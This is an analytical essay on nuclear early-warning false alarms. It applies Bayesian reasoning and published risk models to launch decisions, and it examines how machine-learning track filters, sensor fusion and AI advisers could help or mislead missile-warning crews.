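Radio silence was evidence before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Blum and Paté-Cornell reconstruct what American naval analysts knew in the ten days before the attack. The analysts last intercepted radio signals they attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers on 26 November 1941. After that, according to several reports from Hawaii and the Philippines, there was no sign that the fleet had moved. But two American commanders had warned earlier that year that a raiding force might reach Hawaii undetected, and analysts expected a lot of radio traffic from ships in Japan's island territories. Silence was therefore more likely if the carriers were heading for Hawaii than if they were heading for some of the other possible targets. Blum and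 Paté-Cornell conclude that the silence carried considerable information, which the analysts misread as a lack of news. They chose their probabilities decades later, knowing the outcome, so the case is better evidence for their method than for their exact numbers.

### Why crises make false alarms dangerous

Now suppose the same satellites raise the same alarm during a severe crisis, when the prior odds of an attack are 1 in 1,000. The satellites are as reliable as before, but the probability of an attack after one alarm is now about 91 per cent. The crisis has had the same effect as a second, independent alarm had in peacetime.

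| Evidence | Peacetime (prior odds 1 in 10 million) | Crisis (prior odds 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 0.1% | 91% |
| Radar also raises an alarm, independent errors | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Radar also raises an alarm, 5% shared fault | 2% | 99.5% |
| Working radar detects nothing | 0.001% | 9% |
| Radar out of service, unconnected with an attack | 0.1% | 91% |
| Radar out of service, attacker would cause it half the time | 33% | over 99.9% |

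Good evidence against an attack is less reassuring under the crisis figures. Even when a working radar contradicts the satellites, a 9 per cent chance of an attack remains, which few leaders would find comfortable.

But a prior of 1 in 1,000 for ten minutes is very high. At that rate, the chance of attack over a full day would be about 13 per cent, so the figure could fit only the worst hours of a crisis. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the same alarm would leave the probability at about 9 per cent. The crisis prior is a judgement about what the other side intends, and frightened officials may get it wrong. If they overestimate it a hundredfold, then however good the sensors are, the odds after the alarm will also be a hundred times too high.

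Former launch officer Bruce Blair, quoted in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), said that NORAD's Cold War procedure gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning general information about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, strategic intelligence might already be positive, so one false alarm from one sensor could produce that assessment.

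In the worked example, equal weighting would be about right, because the crisis raises the odds by a factor of 10,000 and a sensor alarm raises them by a factor of 9,900. But if the crisis raised the prior only to 1 in 100,000, NORAD's rule would still produce high confidence, while Bayes' rule would put the probability of an attack at 9 per cent. A fixed rule of "any two out of three" works only if the three kinds of evidence are about equally strong. Intelligence about a crisis is also unlikely to be as precise as a radar track.

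### From probability to a launch decision

A president's decision to launch should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the probability of an attack. Suppose launching on a false alarm would be 100 times worse than failing to launch early in a real attack. A president who wanted to minimise expected harm would then launch only if the odds of an attack were above 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. In the peacetime example, even two independent alarms would not raise the probability that high. The threshold would be higher still for a country whose submarines could retaliate later, because it would lose less by waiting.

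Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, built an early model of this trade-off. They compared four American policies, which they called launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. For each policy, the model gives the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States could not respond, either because the warning and command system had failed or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces. They included the coded locks on the weapons, but described their analysis of how well the forces would survive as "very crude". That is a serious limitation, because the case for launching early depends mainly on how much of the force would survive an attack.

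In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch and concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless they adopted launch on warning. The researchers thought both superpowers expected to have to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's false-alarm data, the researchers estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

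As Barrett and colleagues point out, Wallace's team estimated how often a serious alarm would remain unresolved in a crisis, when leaders might feel great pressure to launch. The team did not estimate how often crises happen, and a leader could also decide to wait, as Yeltsin did in 1995, so the result does not mean a 50 per cent chance of war.

Barrett's team later used part of the same model, and the calculation shows why a few minutes matter so much. They assume the time needed to identify a false alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms are resolved quickly and a few take much longer. If the average is *y* minutes and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−*w*/*y*). Their appendix gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average. For the United States under launch on warning, it gives most likely decision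 times of about 20 minutes for land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles. The chance that a false alarm outlasts the decision time is then about 0.3 per cent for a supposed land-based attack and about 40 per cent for a supposed submarine attack.

### Estimating the risk per year

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They used a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures could combine to cause a disaster. They treated each type of false alarm as a Poisson process, meaning that alarms arrive at random but at a steady average rate. To get the expected number of mistaken launches per year, they multiplied the rate of each type of alarm by the probability of every further failure needed for a launch, then added the results. If the total is *x*, the probability of at least one mistaken launch in a year is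 1 − e^(−*x*).

The model's alarm rates come from Marsh (1985), *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, and from Wallace's team. Between 1977 and 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and either none or two threat assessment conferences. The model assumes that the annual probability of a new US-Russian crisis is most likely 2 per cent and at most 6 per cent, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. In calm periods, it requires two types of sensor to agree before a missile attack conference is held, but in a crisis one unresolved alarm may also be enough.

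The least certain input is what a leader would do after receiving a false but convincing warning. Barrett's team found only one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not launch. They began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on that case. This gave an average launch probability of one in three in calm periods. They found no relevant case during a crisis, so the average for crises stayed at one in two. These figures mostly reflect a lack of data, and anyone who thinks presidents are much more cautious will estimate a much lower risk.

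The 2013 preprint gives two estimates of the annual probability of a mistaken launch. If leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm periods, the mean is about 2 per cent, the median is 0.9 per cent, and the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If they would believe one only in a crisis, the mean is about 1 per cent, the median is 0.3 per cent, and the interval runs from 0.001 to 5 per cent. The means are higher than the medians because a small share of the simulations produced very high risks.

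About half of the mean risk in the broader version therefore comes from crises, even though, on the model's assumptions, the two countries would spend an average of only about half a day per year in one. The model implies roughly one mistaken launch for every two to five crises. That seems high, but the only clear example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, is too little evidence to disprove it. Barrett's team checked their results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record makes an annual probability above 8 per cent hard to defend, but it is consistent with both 2 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

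The model's assumption that Russian warning procedures are roughly equivalent to American ones is also open to criticism. So is its description of a threat assessment conference as normally following agreement between two types of sensor. The conferences of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 came from data faults, when no sensor had detected a missile. The historical rate therefore includes some of the faults that dual phenomenology cannot prevent, but the model does not represent them separately, so an engineer could not use it to calculate how much safer the system would be without a shared computer or message line.

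The model's results for longer decision times are more useful because they compare two cases with the same doubtful inputs. If both countries moved their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median annual risk in the broader version would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

### What can be learned without knowing the numbers

All of these calculations need a prior and error rates that nobody knows. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so there is no record from which to calculate how often attacks happen or how many the sensors would detect. Estimates of the overall risk of nuclear war are little help in judging whether an attack is likely in the next ten minutes. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) used Bayes' theorem and other statistical methods to put the probability of nuclear war during 66 years of history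 at more than 50 per cent. That is an average of just over 1 per cent a year, but it covers crises, accidents and conventional wars that escalate.

False alarms are easier to count, but the total depends on the definition. In *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, a 1981 Harvard Crimson article, Phillips lists 3,703 routine conferences and five threat assessments between January 1979 and June 1980. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessments in the same period, probably because they left out the second alarm of June 1980. Counting every routine conference as a false alarm gives a rate more than 700 times as high as counting only the threat assessments. According to Barrett's team, NORAD has not released new false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s.

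*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, published by Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck in 1995, addresses this uncertainty. It treats probability as a degree of belief and examines how to combine imperfect sensor signals when the probabilities are themselves "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence behind them. The way people average uncertain numbers can make a large difference. Suppose officers think the correct prior is equally likely to be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000. After one alarm, the probability of an attack is 0.1 per cent with the lower prior and 91 per cent with the higher one. Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 83 per cent, well above the simple average of 45 per cent, because the alarm is also evidence that the higher prior was correct. An officer who is unsure whether a crisis has begun therefore can't safely ignore the possibility.

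The fraction of errors that two sensors share is even harder to measure than the rate of false alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that the radar repeats fewer than one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms, officers would need to see about 3,000 of those alarms in a row that the radar did not repeat. At five false alarms a year, that would take almost 600 years. Even at the rate of American missile display conferences between 1977 and 1983, it would take between 12 and 70 years, and engineers would probably replace much of the equipment in that time. Operating experience alone therefore cannot establish that the sensors are independent enough. Engineers also have to trace the data from each sensor to the person who reads it and look for parts that both sensors use.

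Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that breaking a disaster into a sequence of events is useful partly because it can reveal routes to nuclear war that people would otherwise overlook. He also warns that methods developed for nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence. Both points seem to apply to the warning models. Their annual percentages are weak evidence about the real risk, but the limit of 1/*c* on the value of a second alarm holds whatever the prior is, as does the difference between a working sensor that detects nothing and a sensor that is out of service.

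The calculation can also be run backwards, from a decision to the beliefs needed to justify it. With the sensors in this example, an adviser who thinks an attack is more likely than not after one alarm must have put the prior odds for that ten-minute period at 1 in 9,900 or higher. If the adviser also thinks launching by mistake would be 100 times worse than failing to launch early, one alarm could justify a launch only if the prior odds were already about 1 in 100.

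## What AI could check, and what is known to be in use

AI could help check an alarm at several points between the sensor and the president. Most proposals involve machine learning, in which engineers fit software to a large set of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, partly because it can process large amounts of data quickly. Changing the alarm threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other, while software that was better at telling missiles from look-alikes could reduce both.

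Public documents describe five jobs for such software. The jobs vary widely in difficulty and in how far anyone has got with them.

| Job | Input | Output | Most likely error | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a plume | Infrared brightness of a launch over time | The most similar known missile | Assigning an unfamiliar rocket to the wrong type | Proposal |
| Rejecting false tracks | Speed, shape and altitude of a tracked object | A label, real or false | Labelling an unfamiliar missile false | Funded programme, use unconfirmed |
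| Spotting a faulty sensor | The sensor's own readings | A warning that the sensor is unreliable | Mistaking the strange readings of a real attack for a fault | Proposal |
| Correlating many sources | Satellite, radar, video and intelligence data | One alert with a confidence score | Joining unrelated events into one threat | Request for bids, September 2026 |
| Advising a leader | The alarm and its political and military context | Advice that the alarm is probably false | Dismissing a real attack | Proposal |

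### Matching a plume to known launches

A rocket's infrared brightness changes as it climbs into thinner air, and again when one stage burns out and the next ignites. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could compare this pattern with those of known missiles. A close match would make a warning more credible. Sunlight reflected from a cloud has no stages, so it should match poorly.

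Warning crews already identify missile types from their plumes, so the software would speed up or refine an existing step. Its accuracy is unknown, but astronomy offers a rough analogy. *Machine learning-based classification for Single Photon Space Debris Light Curves* (2024) tested software that identifies orbiting objects from the way their reflected light varies. One classifier sorted objects into families with about 90 per cent accuracy on average, but it and the study's other high-performing classifiers tended to mistake Atlas Centaur rocket bodies for Russian GLONASS navigation satellites. The researchers suspect that the two signals are too alike. They also had data on only six Atlas rocket bodies.

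The 90 per cent figure is for debris rather than burning rockets, so it is weak evidence about missile warning. The pattern of errors is more relevant. A rare type that resembles a common one is easy to misclassify, and a second classifier that uses the same data may make the same mistake.

The library of signatures also needs upkeep. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites and is preparing to field a new warning architecture. A new sensor may record the same plume differently, so engineers would have to convert the old signatures or collect new ones. Even a perfect match shows only which missile was launched, not whether the launch is an attack. For example, the Soviet training launches of March 1980 would presumably have matched very well.

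### Rejecting false tracks

The best-documented use of machine learning in American missile warning is a project to discard tracks that don't come from missiles. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into the path of one object. The project began in 2022 as the winning entry in an internal competition at Space Systems Command, which develops and buys equipment for the Space Force. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman is developing the project's software.

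Sodders (2023) gives the official account in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The project's software examines dozens of features of each track, including speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated company page, gives the reduction as 70 per cent.

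The 1,200 false alarms are candidate tracks, and crews presumably reject most of them before any report leaves the ground station. That would be consistent with most of the missiles they do report being real. But Sodders' figures imply only about five real events a month, while Hayes cites six to 20 launches in a single quiet shift at Buckley. The two must be counting different things, and Sodders doesn't define a real event.

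An 80 per cent cut in false tracks would leave 240 of them for each real one. If every real track and one in five false tracks pass the filter, a real track is five times as likely to pass as a false one, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. The filter would save operators a lot of work, but passing it is weak evidence that a track is a missile, let alone part of an attack.

The claim that the software discarded nothing real is difficult to judge because Sodders doesn't say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the proportion was the same as in daily operations, about 83 were. A filter that wrongly discards 3 per cent of real missiles would have an 8 per cent chance of keeping all 83. If half the tracks were real, discarding none of them would be very strong evidence that the software rarely discards real missiles.

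An operator can catch a real missile that the software has mislabelled as false only if the software still shows the track. Northrop's John Stengel told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see.

The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by the second quarter of its 2025 financial year (January to March 2025). Reim also reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start in 2025. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced that it has started, and Northrop still calls the software a "concept" on its web page. The software may be in service without publicity, or the Space Force may have delayed or dropped it.

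### Spotting a faulty sensor

Software can also learn what a working sensor's output normally looks like and flag departures from it. Agahi describes AI that checks sensor readings for unusual patterns, which could indicate a malfunction or unreliable data. Examples might include a detector that reports the same brightness wherever it points, or a sudden rise in background noise.

A nuclear attack would also look unusual, because hundreds of plumes at once, jamming and the flash of a nuclear explosion would all be far outside a sensor's normal record. A monitor trained only on peacetime data might report a fault just when the sensor was most useful. Engineers can reduce this risk by monitoring quantities that an attack should not affect, such as the detector's temperature, or by having the sensor observe a known source.

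### Correlating many sources

The most ambitious system in the public record is one the Pentagon wants to buy. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, requested bids for it in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. Bids were due on 24 September 2026, and DIU does not appear to have announced a winner.

DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports. The software should pick out threats, attribute them to particular actors or weapons, and produce alerts with confidence scores. It must display new data or make them available within five seconds of arrival, with a goal of two seconds. It must also handle bursts of data at around 200 times the normal rate.

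The alerts must support three ways of working. With an "analyst in the loop", a person normally has to act before the process continues. With a "human on the loop", the process continues unless a supervisor intervenes. In an automated workflow, software passes the alert directly to other software. DIU asks for both operator displays and direct links that can drive automated command and control, but does not specify which actions should use which mode.

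The five-second limit applies to data that have already arrived. It would reduce the time people now spend collecting and comparing reports, but not the time it takes a missile to rise above the radar horizon. A fast system could therefore produce its first confidence score several minutes before any radar evidence exists, and it would have to indicate that this evidence was missing.

Correlation can also go wrong when the data are good. If software matches a satellite detection of a test launch with an unrelated radar track, it can make two harmless events look like one attack. DIU requires bidders to show the reasoning behind each output and where the data came from, which would give an analyst some chance of finding the mistake. How well the combined sources can check one another depends on how independent they are.

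### Advising that an alarm is false

Sankaran's War on the Rocks article *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019) proposes an algorithm that would work more like a human adviser. When leaders fear an attack, it could give them arguments that no attack is happening. Sankaran, a political scientist, sees more value in this than in using AI to improve the speed and quality of existing warning, where he thinks the gains might be only incremental. The algorithm would analyze the alarm from several perspectives in addition to the technical data, and engineers would train it on past false alarms and warning failures.

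His models are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, two officers who showed restraint in 1983. Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising US readiness when Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Petrov had a false report of missiles, but the Soviet activity that Perroots faced was real, and the danger lay in how the United States might respond. Software that only tested whether an alarm was true would not have advised Perroots to do nothing. It would also have needed to judge Soviet fears, which a government review later found that Perroots himself had not understood.

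The training data is a more basic problem because every past warning of a nuclear missile attack was false. A program that always answered "false alarm" would get every historical case right but miss a real attack. To learn the difference, the AI adviser would need examples of attacks, which could come only from simulations.

One attraction of Sankaran's proposal is that an adviser limited to raising doubts cannot add to the evidence for a launch, although it could still persuade a leader to ignore a real attack.

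### What the warning system uses now

Some machine learning is probably already in the American warning system. In September 2025 the squadron at Buckley accepted new software for processing satellite data, part of the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) ground system. Space Operations Command described the software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention AI. The contractor, SciTec (2025), claimed that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive, so crews can detect fainter threats sooner. SciTec said in a later press release about FORGE that it used AI and machine learning to process sensor data.

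SciTec's aim is nearly the opposite of Northrop's. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and more sensitive processing could have the same effect. FORGE also makes it harder to tell what happened to Northrop's software, which Northrop designed for the older SBIRS ground system. The algorithms may have moved to FORGE, but neither company has said so.

Automation does not always outperform the people using it. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, an official profile of a Space Force operator, says she beat the system at a key automated task "100% of the time" and that this made missile reports faster and more accurate. The profile doesn't identify the task or say whether it uses AI, and one person's record is anecdotal.

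The public accounts don't show that Northrop's software or DIU's project informs nuclear launch decisions, though Northrop's comes closer. According to DOT&E's *SBIRS HIGH*, a 2016 review by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, SBIRS provides missile warning to the president, among others. A filter in its ground stations could therefore affect which tracks reach the president, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether the filter would handle strategic warnings. DIU refers broadly to space and missile threats, and Military Times discusses its project in the context of conventional missile defence, where operators must ration expensive interceptors.

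Outside experts disagree about how far AI has entered the nuclear system. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it is highly likely that AI is already being integrated. They cite the head of Strategic Command, who called AI "central" to modernising NC3 but insisted that humans would keep the final say. They also cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear laboratories, but that work is about research and the risks of the companies' own models, so it is weak evidence about AI in missile warning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was clearly "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continued, for example on cybersecurity. Both assessments could be right if contractors are adding machine learning to sensor processing while the Pentagon gives priority to other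 uses.

### Missing examples and misleading scores

The satellites have recorded many real launches, from missile tests, space flights and regional wars, as well as many false tracks. Engineers can use these records to train software to tell a missile from a patch of sunlight, but they have no records of a nuclear attack. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that AI can perform extremely well on data similar to its training set but poorly in new conditions, including a real conflict.

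Simulation can fill part of the gap, and DIU favours bidders who can generate or use synthetic data. But a simulated attack reflects its designers' ideas about how an enemy would attack. New missiles create the same problem on a smaller scale. Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, Northrop has to add them to the training scenarios. Until it does, the software has to classify a new missile by its resemblance to older ones.

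A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the alerts with a score of 90 per cent turn out to be real. Engineers can check this for the claim "this is a missile", because they usually learn whether it was one, but not for the claim "this is a nuclear attack", because no alert has ever turned out to be a real nuclear attack.

Even a score for missiles can mislead if the mix of real and false tracks in the training data differs from the mix in operation. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it gives one track a score of 99 per cent. Because the training odds were even, that score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. In daily operations, where Sodders counts 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the odds that the track is real would be 99 to 1,200, or a probability of about 8 per cent. Engineers can correct for this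 if they know the operational mix. To make the same correction for an attack, they would need the prior odds of an attack, which nobody knows and which change in a crisis. If the software reported a likelihood ratio instead, users could at least see that they still had to judge the prior odds.

### Why a low error rate is hard to demonstrate

For the Space Force to be 95 per cent confident that a filter discards fewer than one in 10,000 real missiles, the filter would have to classify about 30,000 real missiles without a mistake. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. For 99.99 per cent confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 9.21 and the number of missiles to about 92,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses multipliers from 2.99 to 9.21 to calculate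 how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

A test that allows no errors can also reject a filter that is good enough. A filter that was twice as good as required, with an error rate of one in 20,000, would have only a 22 per cent chance of making no errors on 30,000 missiles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives a formula that allows for some failures. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, testers need roughly *z*²*p*/*d*² random cases, where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the expected rate and the margin are both one in 20,000, they need about 77,000 cases.

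At the launch rates Hayes cites, and assuming three shifts a day, Buckley would take between 16 months and five years to observe 30,000 launches. At the rate Sodders implies, it would take about 460 years. With Hayes's rates, testers could show that a filter rarely discards the kinds of missile that countries fire often. But many of those are short-range weapons, and a filter that rarely discards them might do worse with a long-range missile on an unusual path.

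False verdicts of a nuclear attack are harder to test for. Operators would have to run the software for 300 years without a false verdict to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it would produce fewer than one per century. A single false verdict during the trial would raise the requirement to about 470 years. Missed attacks are even harder to test for, because a trial with no real attacks is compatible with any miss rate from zero to 100 per cent.

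*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of software that recognises German stop signs and must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. The test works because anyone can photograph stop signs on German streets, so testers can collect a large sample that represents the conditions in which the software will operate. A large sample isn't enough by itself. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that a measured failure rate would be a good guide if every input were equally likely to cause a failure, but that in machine learning some inputs are more likely to cause failures than others. A filter could correctly classify 30,000 missiles of familiar types and then reject every missile of a new type.

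Simulation can get around some of these numbers. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss and Kochenderfer, 2023) describes a method that uses earlier results to steer later tests towards likely failures, then reweights the results by how often each condition should occur in practice. The method needs orders of magnitude fewer samples than would otherwise be required, and it already supplements the certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

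Engineers have a good idea of the conditions an aircraft is likely to meet as it approaches a runway. For a nuclear attack, they would have to guess both the conditions and how often each would occur. Suppose a simulation shows that software misses one attack in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that real attacks differ from the simulated ones in a way that makes it miss half of them. The overall chance of missing an attack is then about 0.5 per cent, or 5,000 times the simulated rate, and running more simulations would not reduce it.

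The Pentagon already tests warning software on both real and simulated events. In the 2016 SBIRS trial, testers used real events, playbacks of recorded events and simulated satellite data, and kept the old ground system running alongside the new one. DOT&E describes a similar combination of real events and simulations in 2019. The detailed results are classified. Running the old and new systems together is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, but testers have to rely on simulations to represent an attack. In missile defence, which deals with many of the same threats, simulations have not kept up. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reports that testers found gaps in the models they need to assess new defences against evolving missiles.

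### Would software have caught the old faults?

Supporters can reply that software doesn't need examples of nuclear war to recognise an equipment fault. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms and argues that AI could help operators tell a faulty sensor from a real threat.

Software could in principle have identified five of the seven alarms discussed earlier as false. The moon, which set off the Thule alarm in 1960, has a predictable position, and a catalogue of orbiting objects might have identified the falling rocket body at Mount Hebo in 1979. In November 1979 and June 1980, software could have compared the warnings with sensor data, as staff did by hand. In 1983, a good track filter might have detected that the bright spots did not move like rockets, though that would have depended on how much detail the Soviet satellites recorded. The other two alarms,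 over the Kuril Islands and Norway, involved real rockets.

But a broken sensor is not the accepted cause of any of the seven. A monitor would have needed access to the computers and message lines as well as the sensor readings to find the data faults of 1979 and 1980. Most of the fixes are simple. For example, comparing two sets of missile counts requires no machine learning. Machine learning is more useful where nobody can write a reliable rule, as with recognizing sunlight on clouds.

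People recognised all seven alarms as false, so the main benefit of software in such cases would be speed. In June 1980, a five-second automatic comparison with direct sensor data could have stopped SAC from ordering its bomber crews to start their engines.

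## Whether an AI check is independent of the alarm

That comparison would have worked because the direct sensor data had not passed through the faulty chip. An AI check can expose an error that arises after the point where the program takes its data. An earlier error is already in the program's input, and better analysis may not be able to remove it.

### Reprocessing old data or making a new observation

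The argument against counting an AI verdict as a second source has four premises:

1. A satellite records infrared light, and software turns the recording into an alarm.
2. An AI program that receives only this recording can reinterpret it but cannot add an observation to it.
3. If sunlight or a bad detector has made the recording misleading, the AI program starts from the same misleading recording.
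4. A second source confirms an alarm only to the extent that it would not repeat the first source's mistakes.

It follows that the program can catch mistakes in the older software but cannot replace a radar, which makes its own measurement.

The second premise is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Let *X* be whether there is an attack, *D* the recording and *f*(*D*) the program's verdict. Then *I*(*X*; *f*(*D*)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*), where *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. For an analyst who had already extracted all the information about *X* in the recording, the verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

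Reprocessing a recording can help because no real analyst has extracted everything from it. The older software may reduce several seconds of images to a single yes or no, while a better program may find that the bright spot in those images never moved. Suppose that 60 of every 100 false satellite alarms come from software that misread a good recording, and 40 from recordings that no method could tell from a real plume. A perfect AI program would reject the 60 and repeat the 40. Its agreement could therefore multiply the odds of an attack by at most 2.5, under the 1/*c* limit on sources that share errors, whereas the independent radar in the earlier example multiplied them by 9,900. The program's disagreement would be more useful, because a perfect program would never reject a real missile.

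Training on thousands of past launches can improve an AI program's reading of a recording, as experience improves an expert's. But that training provides information about what plumes usually look like, not about whether a missile is in the air now. Engineers could also give the program a second source of information, such as the position of the moon or notices of planned launches. The independence would then come from the added information, which a much simpler program could probably use too.

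A later recording from the same satellite is only partly independent of the alarm. It is a new observation, so random noise tends to cancel out across recordings, and it can help distinguish a rocket, which should climb, from a patch of sunlight, which fades or stays put. But a badly calibrated detector would distort every recording in the same way.

### Three old alarms

In June 1980, a program that received only NORAD's outgoing messages would have had no sensor data to compare them with, so it could have judged them only by their erratic numbers. Even a check aimed at a known fault can fail, as NORAD's software change did on 6 June. By then, the same component had already caused two false warnings. The Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter mentions an earlier one, on 28 May, which lasted six seconds and was immediately recognised by staff as an anomaly.

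When sunlight caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, a better program could have used only the detail that the satellite had recorded. If the light had overwhelmed the detectors, some detail would have been lost before any program received the data. Richter and Tom cite two studies, from 2019 and 2020, in which researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy examined what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Such work could prevent some false alarms, but it would not confirm an alarm through a second physical effect.

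Reprocessing the radar data with AI might have strengthened the mistake about the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. Wright (2015) reports in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* that Russian analysis of the data suggested an American Trident missile. The Nuclear Museum says the rocket was about the size of a Trident II and much bigger than those in earlier tests, although Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962. An AI program trained on those launches would have had no example of a rocket this large, and its closest match might well have been the Trident.

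Norway's undelivered launch notice, which gave a window of 15 January to 10 February, would probably have been more useful than reprocessing the radar data. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Russia has never officially disclosed the details of its response, so outsiders can't say how much more a program could have extracted from that data.

New observations have a good record of ending false alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms from the American, Soviet and Russian warning systems. In three of them, officers decided not to respond when space-based sensors showed no sign of an attack.

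### How fusion can hide a missing confirmation

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended AI for early warning and for fusing data from several sensors, partly to "validate single sensor detections". Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, quotes and criticises the recommendation. Fusion can conflict with validation, because an officer who wants to validate a satellite detection needs to know what the radar detected by itself, and fusion can merge the satellite and radar data.

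Engineers can have software search each sensor's data for missiles separately and then combine the results, or they can merge the satellite and radar measurements first and search the merged data. Merging first may reveal a faint object that neither sensor would report alone, but it leaves no separate satellite and radar results to compare.

Suppose a fusion program gives an officer only a combined likelihood ratio of 9,900. The officer can't tell whether the satellite supplied all of it while the radar was out of service, or the satellite supplied a ratio of 100 and the radar one of 99. The difference matters if each sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance, in any ten-minute period, of an unrecognised fault that makes it report an attack. One sensor can then never justify a ratio above 1,000, however clear its data look, but two sensors with unrelated faults could together justify up to a million.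 The figure of 9,900 is therefore at least 9.9 times too high if it came from the satellite alone, but may be sound if it came from both sensors.

There is still a good case for fusion, even apart from its tolerance of a failed sensor. Averaging the measurements of two equally accurate sensors cuts random error by about 29 per cent. Strictly requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. If each sensor detects 90 per cent of attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect only 81 per cent of attacks, while at least one will detect 99 per cent.

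Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, faculty members at the National Defense University, describe this drawback in *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018). Ground software may require several nuclear-detonation sensors to agree before it issues a report. Insiders call the result "the silent sensor syndrome". A report becomes less likely, and the government has to field more sensors to compensate.

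A fusion program can weigh a strong detection against a weak one instead of applying a fixed rule, and engineers can keep the separate readings on display. But Richter and Tom point out that officers under extreme time pressure may simply rely on a high-confidence fused verdict. Tamburrini adds that checking an AI system's output may use up the time the system saved.

### What Chinese writings reveal about fusion

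Richter and Tom's study applies this concern to China, based partly on technical evidence. Researchers linked to the Korla Missile Test Complex, a military site in Xinjiang, proposed sensor fusion to make ballistic missile detection faster and more automatic. Other military researchers published methods in 2017 and 2018 that combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one output.

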